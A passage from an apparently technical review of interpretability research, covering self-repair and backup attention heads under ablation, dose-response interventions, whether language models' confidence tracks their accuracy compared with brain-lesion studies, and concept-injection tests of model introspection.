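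This test is somewhat circular, because the original researchers identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads changed, which is close to what the new method does. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the answer. Their method scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

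A more informative control tested whether any damage would bring out the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth in the model and in how much removing them hurt the task and changed the output. When these sets were removed instead of the name movers, the known backups scored 0.40 on average, slightly worse than guessing. The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, with no sign that they respond to damage in general.

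The experimenter has to know roughly which parts to put in $S$. Including just one of the three name movers still gives a score of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowers it to 0.74. The method is a much weaker guide outside this one well-studied circuit. In twelve tests on four groups of heads, the score agreed in direction with a separate measurement of repair eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

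### Damage in doses

An ordinary ablation compares a model that has a signal with one that lacks it, and two points are not enough to tell a steady response from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. They asked four instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured how far the logit for the correct verdict exceeded the logit for the wrong one. Each model had one or two "core" neurons, and setting these to the values they take on the partner statement cut that lead by 53% to 57%.

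The researchers then set the core neurons to intermediate values. If a neuron's activity is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, its value at dose $\lambda$ is

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = -1$ it has the value it would take on the partner statement, so it indicates the wrong statement. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between these two values and carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

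Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing it with the average, 2, is a dose of 0 for both statements. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of +2 for the false one, which doubles it. Mean ablation is neutral on average over a balanced set of statements, but not on every pair. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose that mean ablation gives two of GPT-2 Small's name movers, and it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

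To find out what a later part contributes at a given dose, they held the core at that dose and replaced the later part's activity with what it would be on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the same dose. The drop in the correct verdict's lead is the part's contribution, so a negative contribution means that the part was working against the verdict. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contributions came close to a straight line:

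$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the signal, and in which direction. A part with a positive slope passes the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a relay, and a part with a negative slope a counterweight.

For one late neuron in Mistral, own is −0.39 and $\gamma$ is −0.40. It lowers the correct verdict's lead by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no signal. An experimenter who removed the signal would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might record that as repair, even though the neuron still lowers the lead after the damage.

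### A line or a switch?

The next table gives invented contributions from four kinds of part as the signal from some other part fades.

| Signal | Constant copy | Steady backup | Switched backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Half | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions of the counterweight and both backups each rise by 1 when the signal disappears, so an ablation study that reports only the change would show the same compensation for all three. Measuring their contributions in the intact model distinguishes the counterweight from the backups. Distinguishing the two backups from each other requires a measurement at half signal, because both contribute nothing until the signal weakens.

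A steady backup can therefore look dormant even though its response is a straight line. The one in the table has own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −1, which happen to cancel at full signal. Real models contain such parts. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to another neuron in Mistral with own = 0.095 and $\gamma$ = −0.093, which gives a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 with no signal from the core.

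The backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues is also steady. Its contribution grows in proportion to the damage, with no threshold at which it switches on. If the main parts lose a tenth of their strength, so that $q = 0.9$, removing the backup lowers the answer's strength from 1 to 0.9. At $q = 0.5$, removing it lowers the strength to 0.5. The proof establishes that certain measurements can miss a backup, and a fixed linear response is enough for this to happen.

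### What the measurements favour

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later parts that the core could affect, most of them single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers chose parts whose output weights strongly raise or lower words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models.

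The count of 68 is evidence that the parts respond to the signal, but not that they respond in a straight line, since a switch would also produce a slope. The half-signal measurements give evidence about the shape. When the researchers fitted each line without the half-signal measurement and then used the line to predict it, the typical error was 9% of the part's range. For a part that jumped to its full contribution somewhere between full and zero signal and stayed there, the error would be more than 40%. A slightly curved response fits better than a straight one, and the responses level off beyond full reversal, so the results support a gradual response more firmly than a linear one.

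The dormant backups studied by Gong and colleagues also respond gradually. The researchers turned the three name movers down by a quarter at a time and, at each stage, measured the size of the backups' output and the loss from removing a backup.

| Name movers turned down by | Backups' output, relative to intact | Extra loss from removing a backup (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
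| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both columns rise in nearly equal steps from the first quarter on. A threshold would have left the early rows flat.

However, these figures are averages over many prompts, and those in the table are also averages over eight heads. If each head had a sharp threshold that varied between prompts, the average would still rise smoothly. Ruling that out would require looking at responses on single prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a part that isn't coupled to the signal in the intact model could become active only under ablation, and that their results don't rule this out in other settings.

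The models' weights provide some evidence that the coupling exists before any damage. Later parts whose input weights line up more closely with what the core writes tend to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Calculating this alignment doesn't require running the models. But the alignment predicts how much a part does in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it is not specific evidence about compensation. The same parts also respond in versions of the models without instruction training, so instruction training did not create the coupling.

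### Could it be the normalisation?

If the ablation shrank the residual stream, the final normalisation would enlarge everything left in it, and later parts would seem to contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues checked this for one example neuron in each of three models and found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. That maximum came at a dose beyond the normal range, and at full reversal, the most extreme dose within that range, the figure was 0.6%. Rescaling also cannot explain why several of their neurons changed from opposition to support, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number does not change its sign.

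Rushing and Nanda had attributed possibly 30% of the self-repair of heads' direct effects to normalisation. The 4.5% does not correct that estimate, because it is a share of the change in one neuron's contribution, while the 30% is a share of all the repair that follows the loss of a head. The interventions also differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with output from unrelated text, which usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in a value from the opposite statement, which need not shorten it, and in two of the three models large doses lengthened it on true statements. They say that the effect of normalisation is real for ablations that delete something and that experimenters should control for it. The older estimate is rough, but it is more relevant to the ablations that most people run.

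### The same heads under both methods

Both groups studied the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, so it is the best place to compare them. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two of the three name movers and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed their law, all with negative slopes. They list five of the seven as backup name movers, with slopes from −0.02 to −0.13. The steepest slope, −0.89, belongs to a head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to produce.

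Measurements by Gong and colleagues also suggest that weaker suppression contributes to the compensation. When they removed the name movers, the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups went from lowering the right name's lead by 0.77 logits to raising it by 0.39. That change of 1.17 is slightly larger than the backups' increase of 1.11, and weaker suppression probably accounts for much of it.

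Another suppressing head seemed at first not to follow the law. Its response fell and then rose as the signal faded, so a straight line fitted it badly. The stronger suppressing head lies between this head and the name movers, and when Ahmad and colleagues held it fixed too, the response became almost perfectly straight. A bent response is therefore not good evidence of a switch unless the experimenter has also held the parts in between fixed.

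The two studies do disagree about one head, head 6 of layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are missing. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. The disagreement must come from how each group changed the signal or measured the response. Ahmad and colleagues altered only two of the three name movers, but the third is in the same layer as this head and cannot affect it. The head may be responding to the loss of the name movers' average output, which zeroing removes and an exchange of names largely preserves.

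### When the same output counts for more

A part can become more important after another part is damaged, even if its own output stays the same, because later parts respond differently to that output. In the toy example, the backup's activity stays at 1 and only the factor $(1-q)$ changes.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure this by comparing two experiments on a single part. In the first, the model runs on the normal prompt, and only that part's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. In the second, the model runs on the different prompt, and only that part's normal output is restored. If later layers just added up what they received, both experiments would measure the same effect. Any difference is an interaction between the part and the rest of the model.

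In the toy model, if the different prompt silences both the main parts and the backup, spoiling the backup alone loses 0 and restoring it alone gains 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, which is why experiments that spoil one head at a time make them look unimportant. They also changed the output of six heads with various roles by degrees, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the change, which is a third result in favour of a gradual response.

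Restoring single parts can reveal a backup while the main parts are inactive, but it misses other parts. For example, the heads that detect a repeated name show almost no effect when restored alone, because their information is useful only if other heads pass it on. In GPT-2 Medium, the rankings of heads from the two experiments had a correlation of only 0.15 on the name task.

Interactions also explain an odd result for larger sets of heads. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the right name's lead by 3.68 logits, but replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit's outputs replaced, the other heads must on balance have been reducing the right name's lead.

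### Redundancy and self-repair as matters of degree

The two accounts differ more in vocabulary than in data. Gong and colleagues use "waking up" for what is, as far as anyone has measured, a gradual increase that begins with the first loss of signal. The standing coupling that Ahmad and colleagues describe can leave a part with no visible role until something else fails. The accounts disagree in substance only about parts with a true threshold, and neither study has clearly found such a part.

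"Self-repair" is still a fair name for the effect, because later parts of the model change what they contribute and offset some of the loss. But the name is misleading if it suggests that the model reacts to the damage itself. The responses measured so far are to a weaker signal, so they should also occur in an undamaged model whenever an ordinary prompt produces a weak signal.

Redundancy and self-repair differ by degree. A copy that contributes the same amount with or without damage is pure redundancy, and a backup that contributes nothing until the signal weakens is pure self-repair. GPT-2 Small's backups are in between, since they made about a third of their eventual direct contribution before the name movers were removed. When an answer survives damage, we may only be able to estimate how much of it each explains.

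A part that opposes the answer in the intact model belongs under neither heading, because it never did the lost part's job. Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" more broadly, for any part with a negative slope. By their fit, one component of an attention head in Mistral raises the correct verdict's lead by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 with no signal from the core. That component always supports the verdict, and does so more when the core fails, which is much closer to what most people mean by a backup. The sign of the slope doesn't determine the sign of the contribution, so an experimenter needs to know both.

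Neither group asked a model about itself. The true-or-false task is closest in form because the answer is a one-word judgement, and the same method could be used on "Do you know the story of Cinderella?" The dose axis requires a second question that differs in one detail and has the opposite correct answer. A question about a fairy tale that doesn't exist would work if the intact model answers both questions correctly.

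## Does a model's confidence fail together with its ability to answer?

A language model's stated confidence is a prediction of how likely its answer is to be right. Experimenters can check this prediction on hundreds of questions, so confidence is one of the easiest self-reports to study with ablation. If damage makes a model worse at answering, its confidence should fall too, but whether it appears to fall depends partly on how the experimenter scores it.

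### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, stating 95% confidence on 100 of them and 65% on the other 100. It gets 95 of the first group and 65 of the second right, so its accuracy and average confidence are both 80%. Damage then lowers its accuracy to 50%, but it still states the same confidence on each question. Its average confidence is now too high, and the model no longer has correct knowledge of how often it is right.

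Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, use two common scores for such errors. The expected calibration error sorts $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The Brier score is the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

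Unlike the two scores, the pairwise ranking described earlier measures only whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It counts how often the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. The table gives all these measures for three ways the invented model might behave after the damage.

| | Average confidence | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong | Brier score |
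|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, 80% right | 80% | 0 | 73% | 0.14 |
| 65% and 35% right in the two halves, confidence unchanged | 80% | 0.30 | 65% | 0.32 |
| 50% right in both halves, confidence unchanged | 80% | 0.30 | 50% | 0.36 |
| 65% and 35% right in the two halves, confidence falls to match | 50% | 0 | 65% | 0.23 |

The second and third rows have the same average confidence and calibration error, but in the third the model no longer gives higher confidence to the questions it is more likely to get right, as it still does in the second. Good calibration can also be nearly worthless. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

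The ranking score is also flawed, because it depends on how often the model is right. It falls from 73% in the first row to 65% in the last, although confidence fits accuracy perfectly in both. Psychologists deal with this using a measure called meta-d′. In a task with two alternatives, d′ measures how well a person tells the alternatives apart, in units of the noise in their evidence. An ideal observer's d′ determines how well their confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to match the separation in a person's actual ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is ideally 1. It is 0.5 for someone with a d′ of 2 whose ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.

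Experimenters can also infer a model's confidence from its choices instead of asking for it, as they do with animals, which can't state theirs. In the Delegate Game, from *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. The measure is the correlation between choosing to answer and having answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. Among 11 undamaged models, the highest correlation was 0.32. Some models also delegated far too often and others too rarely. This is a separate failing, because a model can delegate too much or too little overall and still pass on the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

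### Brain damage that harms confidence and spares performance

*The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviewed evidence that the accuracy of people's confidence can vary separately from their performance. The clearest test in patients, *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014), compared seven patients who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex with eleven who had temporal-lobe damage and nineteen healthy people. Each person completed 200 perception trials, judging which of two circles contained more dots, and 200 memory trials, judging which of two words had appeared on a list. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every judgement.

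| | Prefrontal damage | Temporal-lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: correct | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Dots: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Dots: meta-d′/d′ | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: meta-d′/d′ | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were about as confident as everyone else, but their confidence in the dots task was much less related to whether they were right. An experimenter who looked only at average confidence would have missed the deficit.

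The program made the dots task harder after two correct answers and easier after an error, so the groups could have reached equal accuracy even if the patients saw less well. The difference in the number of dots that each group needed to stay at that accuracy is better evidence that the patients saw normally. It was 3.7 for the prefrontal patients and 3.5 for healthy people.

The study's other weaknesses are harder to answer. It had only seven patients, their lesions extended into neighbouring areas, and their difference from the temporal-lobe patients was only borderline significant. Fleming and colleagues also point out that impaired confidence about perception with spared confidence about memory is a single dissociation, so perceptual confidence may simply be more demanding. The healthy people scored lower on it too, which fits that explanation. The patients were also tested at least six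 months after surgery, so their confidence about memory may have failed at first and then recovered.

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) temporarily silenced brain regions in macaque monkeys. A monkey saw four pictures in a row, judged whether a test picture had been among them, and then placed a high or low bet on its judgement. Brain scans had linked confidence about the first three pictures to a region in area 9 of the prefrontal cortex, and confidence about the last picture to a region in area 6. The researchers silenced each region with the drug muscimol in nine sessions. Silencing the area 9 region weakened the link between bets and correct judgements only for the first three pictures, while silencing the area 6 region weakened it only for the last. Recognition did not measurably change, and injecting salt water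 instead had no effect on the bets.

This is a double dissociation between two kinds of confidence. The dissociation between confidence and recognition is still single, because neither injection impaired recognition while sparing the bets. Muscimol also has the problem that Otchy and colleagues found in rats and finches, where silencing a region disrupted skills that survived its destruction. Permanent lesions offer some reassurance. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that monkeys' introspection about memory depends on the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Miyamoto's group later silenced a third region, area 10. According to Juntendo University (2018), this impaired the monkeys' confidence about pictures they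 had never seen but not their ability to recognise them as new.

In rats, however, the orbitofrontal cortex does seem to matter. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right according to which was stronger. Water arrived after an unpredictable delay if the choice was right and never if it was wrong, so the time a rat was willing to wait indicated its confidence. On a small share of correct trials the researchers withheld the water, to see how long the rat would have stayed. They worked out the best waiting time for a rat with confidence $C$:

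$$\text{wait} = \tau \ln\frac{C}{1-C} + \tau \ln\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is 1.5 seconds, a constant that sets the typical delay, and $\kappa$ is the rate at which the rat could earn water by starting a new trial. If $\kappa\tau$ is 0.2, a rat that is 90% confident should wait 5.4 seconds, and one that is 60% confident should wait 2.7. The rats behaved much as the formula predicts, and longer waits went with more accurate choices. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted this use of waiting but did not affect the accuracy of the choices.

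The formula's two terms help show whether the inactivation only made the rats impatient. Impatience changes the second term, which lengthens or shortens every wait by the same amount. Only a change in the first term weakens the link between how long a rat waits and whether it was right.

### A null result and its explanations

Experiments on healthy people have been less consistent. Rounis and colleagues reported that magnetic pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their own perception, while their performance stayed constant. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to reproduce this in two experiments and found no impairment in either. The first experiment compared different groups of people and also stimulated a control site, and the second compared the same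 people under different conditions.

The region may still play a part. In *Response to Ruby et al*, a reply to critics, Bor's group suggested that the network might adapt within seconds of stimulation, or that stimulation at safe levels might be too weak to disturb it.

*Perceptual metacognition of human faces* later reported a positive result from stimulating a nearby target, the lateral prefrontal cortex. Participants received 20 seconds of pulses there, and also at a control site, before judging the orientation or emotion of faces. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, still called the evidence from stimulation inconsistent and registered a plan for two more experiments. The evidence that confidence can fail alone therefore comes mainly from the lesions and the injections.

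### Do answers and confidence use the same parts of a model?

The most direct test in language models points to the opposite conclusion. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce an estimate of whether it will be right. The study used five sets of mostly factual questions and eight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

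They trained a probe to estimate the models' confidence instead of asking the models for it. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and calculated the share that were right. The probe learned to predict this share from the model's last-layer activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer. If a model got a question right 47% of the time, the probe's output should have been 0.47. On new questions, its calibration error was usually below 0.05.

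Their first method was causal tracing. They took a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and replaced the input for the person's name with zeros. They then restored the model's normal activity at a single layer and token, and repeated this for every location. They predicted that if restoring one location brought the probability of the right answer halfway back to normal, the probe's output would also come halfway back. This prediction beat chance in 403 of 414 tests, each on one question in one model, and usually explained more than 60% of the variance in the probe's output.

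In one exception, the question was who owns Google Street View. Restoring the word "Google" lowered the probability of the answer "Google" but raised the probe's output. Teplica and colleagues suspect that the model suppresses words it has already read, much as some heads in GPT-2 Small suppress a name. They also found that information about the answer and information about confidence often reached the end of the question through attention heads in different layers.

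Next they zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy and the probe's average output. With $m$ for accuracy and $p$ for the probe's output, they predicted

$$m_\text{clean} - m_\text{ablated} = \bigl|\,p_\text{ablated} - p_\text{clean}\bigr|.$$

The paper estimated what chance would produce by shuffling the results among the layers 10,000 times. The prediction did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. The paper reports a median $R^2$, the share of variance explained, of 0.33, but the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.5. Those values range from −0.81 to 0.93. In the six combinations with negative values, guessing the average accuracy for every layer would have been closer than the prediction.

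The third method removed layers in random groups. Each layer had a 20% chance of removal in each of 2,000 trials, and a regression estimated how much each layer mattered to accuracy and to the probe. The two sets of estimates agreed better than chance in 31 of 32 tests, but the agreement was loose, with an $R^2$ between 0.06 and 0.53 and a median of 0.20.

### What else could make them move together?

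Beating chance is a low standard here. For Llama 2 13B Chat on one question set, the single-layer prediction had an $R^2$ of −0.81 and still passed the test with P below 0.0001, because shuffled results fitted even worse. So the 36 successes establish that accuracy and the probe's output are related, but we can infer little from them about how closely.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change in the probe's output. Suppose an ablation cuts accuracy from 60% to 20% while the probe's output rises from 0.6 to 1. Both changed by 0.4, so the prediction fits perfectly, even though the probe's output, read as confidence, is now 0.8 too high. Teplica and colleagues used the absolute change because severe damage sometimes raises the output. They also tested a simpler prediction that is more relevant to self-knowledge, that the probe's output still equals accuracy after the damage. This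 prediction beat chance in 27 of the 38 cases.

General damage could also make accuracy and the probe's output change together. Zeroing an early or late MLP layer can leave a model unable to write coherent language, as the paper acknowledges. Its accuracy will then collapse, and the probe's output will probably change too, whether or not the two have anything special in common. Shuffling the layers does not control for this, because removing some layers does more general harm than removing others. The random groups may have a worse version of this problem, since a typical trial removed about 13 of Llama 2 7B's 64 attention and MLP layers at once. A better control would compare ablations that do equal harm to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Causal tracing is less affected because it damages only the input for one name and then restores activity.

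The probe also makes the results harder to interpret, because it is the experimenters' classifier and the model may never use the information it reads. It was trained on an undamaged model, so its output after an ablation may reflect activity unlike anything in its training. It also reads the last layer, which is affected by damage to earlier layers. Even if one part of the model judged an answer after another part had retrieved it, breaking the retrieval would change both accuracy and confidence. To find the part that judges, an experimenter would have to look for damage like that of Fleming's patients, which disturbs confidence but leaves accuracy alone. Ablating whole layers is a coarse way to look for it, because one layer can contain dozens of heads or thousands of neurons.

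Resilience to small ablations makes the single-layer results even harder to interpret. If later layers compensate for most of the loss, accuracy and the probe's output both stay near their normal values, and the few layers whose ablation is very harmful determine how well the prediction fits. When neither measure changes, the two could depend on the same parts, or each could have its own backup. The random groups were meant to get around this resilience, but they damage the model more.

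Despite these objections, the experiments still support the claim that, in these models, information about whether an answer will be right depends on much of the processing that retrieves the answer. They don't rule out separate parts for confidence, and they don't show whether the same is true of the confidence a model states.

### The confidence a model puts into words

A model's stated confidence is often a much worse guide to whether its answer is right than what a probe can extract. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's probabilities over possible next words separates right from wrong answers considerably better than its stated confidence does.

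Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason inside models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked, but the directions they used in the residual stream were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04). Adding the confidence direction to the activations changed the confidence the models stated. On mathematics problems, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the sign.

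The right angle between the two directions is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, and two probes can use different directions even when the quantities they predict are correlated. Miao and Ungar also computed the directions with a simpler method, subtracting average activations. The cosine then reached 0.26 when the models only rated their confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when they solved the problem and rated their confidence in a single response. The relationship between the directions therefore depends on the method and the prompt.

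Zhao and colleagues compared the parts of a model that influence its confidence with the parts that influence its answer. They had two models, each with about 3 billion parameters, answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured confidence as the average logit of high ratings minus the average logit of low ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, only three of the ten parts with the most influence on this difference were also among the ten with the most influence on the answer. The parts that influenced confidence were mostly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

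These parts respond to the answer the model gave, but barely to whether it is true. The researchers selected wrong answers that the model was confident about and replaced each with the right one before asking for the rating. The difference between high and low ratings fell by 8.5 logits on average, compared with 7.7 when they substituted another plausible but wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true.

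Ablating the ten parts for confidence, by replacing their outputs with averages, cut Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. Low confidence on every question could produce such scores without better self-knowledge, because the model was usually wrong on these questions and the averages came from cases in which its confidence had collapsed. A model that was right 20% of the time and always gave 20% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Subtracting only part of the overconfident signal gave a worse calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that the full ablation had removed information about individual questions. On multiple-choice questions, the full ablation changed the calibration error only from 0.171 to 0.166 and made the Brier score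 slightly worse.

The ten parts show no sign of backing one another up. In Qwen2.5-3B, the losses from ablating them one at a time add up to 20.3 logits, while the loss from ablating all ten together is 8.5. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, removing the name movers and their backups together caused a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses. One would expect a smaller joint loss if several parts lie along the same path, because breaking the path twice does little more harm than breaking it once.

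*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives a more favourable account of stated confidence, based mainly on Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings were reasonably well calibrated. It traces the rating to the line break just after the answer. The model gathers information from the answer there, before the request for a rating appears, and later tokens retrieve it. Replacing the activity at the line break in a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence one lowered the stated rating. But changing the activity at the token that produces the start of the answer did not affect the rating, even though the answer depends on that token. Activity at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the answer's words explained 10%.

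In these experiments too, the information could take alternative routes. When the prompt had over a hundred tokens between the answer and the rating, preventing the last token from reading the line break had no effect, presumably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. With a very short prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control. In Magistral, a model that writes out its reasoning first, ablating the line break had no visible effect because the reasoning text carried the information in many places.

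The newer work therefore only partly agrees with Teplica and colleagues. It confirms that models contain information about whether they are likely to be right, but it adds a later stage that turns some of this information into a stated number. In small models, this stage may use very little of the information. Damage could impair this stage alone, as in Fleming's patients, or it could impair the answers without changing the stated number.

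None of these experiments damaged a model's ability to answer and then asked how confident it was. In the closest test, experimenters replaced the activity at the answer's tokens in Gemma with averages, and the model's confidence dropped to the lowest level. But this kept the model from using information about its answer and left its knowledge intact. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small model like those they tested might still state 90% confidence after an ablation halved its accuracy, even if a probe like that of Teplica and colleagues detected the loss.

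## Which parts can be removed without changing a model's report of an internal state?

An experimenter has to compare a model's stated confidence with hundreds of answers to check it. A report of an internal state is easier to check if the experimenter created the state, as in Lindsey's concept injection. Two research groups have since interfered with parts of smaller models to find out which parts such reports depend on.

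### Putting a known state into a model

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. This gives a vector $v$. During the test he added it to the residual stream $h$ at one layer,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. He did this at every token from just before the question to the end of the answer. The prompt told the model in advance that he might inject "thoughts". A trial was a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word itself, and then named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

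Most trials failed even at the best settings. The model often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one failure, injecting "ocean" clearly affected the model's choice of words but not its report. The output was: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey calls a report introspective if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, it must be grounded in the state it describes, and the state's influence on it must be internal. A model that writes three sentences about bread and then concludes that somebody injected "bread" fails the third criterion, because it has only read its own output, which anyone could do. Finally, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers something about its state before or while reporting it.

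The last criterion excludes correct reports that a model can produce without recognising its internal state. Suppose a model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and an injection then makes "love" the most likely next word. The sentence is true and the state caused it, but nothing in the model recognised the state before the word came out. The question about injected thoughts is harder to answer this way, because an injection that makes the word "bread" more likely doesn't thereby make "yes" more likely. Lindsey treats success on this question as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, which he says he did not demonstrate directly.

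### One layer at a time

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the test on Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, using 500 concepts injected at layer 37. The model detected about 38% of the injections and raised no false alarms. The detection rate ranged from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "silk". In a separate test, the researchers started the model's answer with a sentence claiming detection and let it fill in the concept. This measures whether the model can name a concept even when it would otherwise have denied noticing anything.

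They then mean-ablated the later layers one at a time, using averages from trials without an injection, so each layer lost only its response to the injected concept. Ablating any single attention layer barely changed detection, but ablating the MLP in layer 45 cut it from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Copying that MLP's output from an injection trial into a trial without one also clearly increased claims of detection, which no other component's output did.

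The researchers also studied the 50 individual attention heads with the most estimated influence on the model's choice between "Yes" and "No". They trained probes to distinguish the concepts the model usually detected from those it usually missed. Adding a head's output to a probe's input lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average.

The paper gives two possible explanations for the attention results. Detection may rely on redundant circuits, so that no single head or layer is essential, or it may depend mostly on the MLPs and little or not at all on attention. The paper's discussion of limitations favours some role for attention, because the attention layers together seem to help pass on the signal. An attribution analysis, which removes nothing and instead estimates how much of the injection's effect passes through each part, attributed a substantial share to attention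 in layers 39 and 61 for several concepts.

If those two layers contribute, a duplicate elsewhere could explain why removing one of them has so little effect. Self-repair by later components could explain it for layer 39, but is unlikely to for layer 61, which is the model's last layer and is followed only by its own MLP. The layers' contribution might also be too small to change many answers. The researchers did not ablate several attention layers together, so their experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, or whether attention plays any role at all.

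### Gates and evidence carriers

To study parts smaller than a whole MLP layer, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of MLP layers. A transcoder splits an MLP's output into many features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text and contributes to the output along a fixed direction $w$. To change a feature's activity from its current value $F$ to a target $T$, they added $(T-F)\,w$ to the MLP's output.

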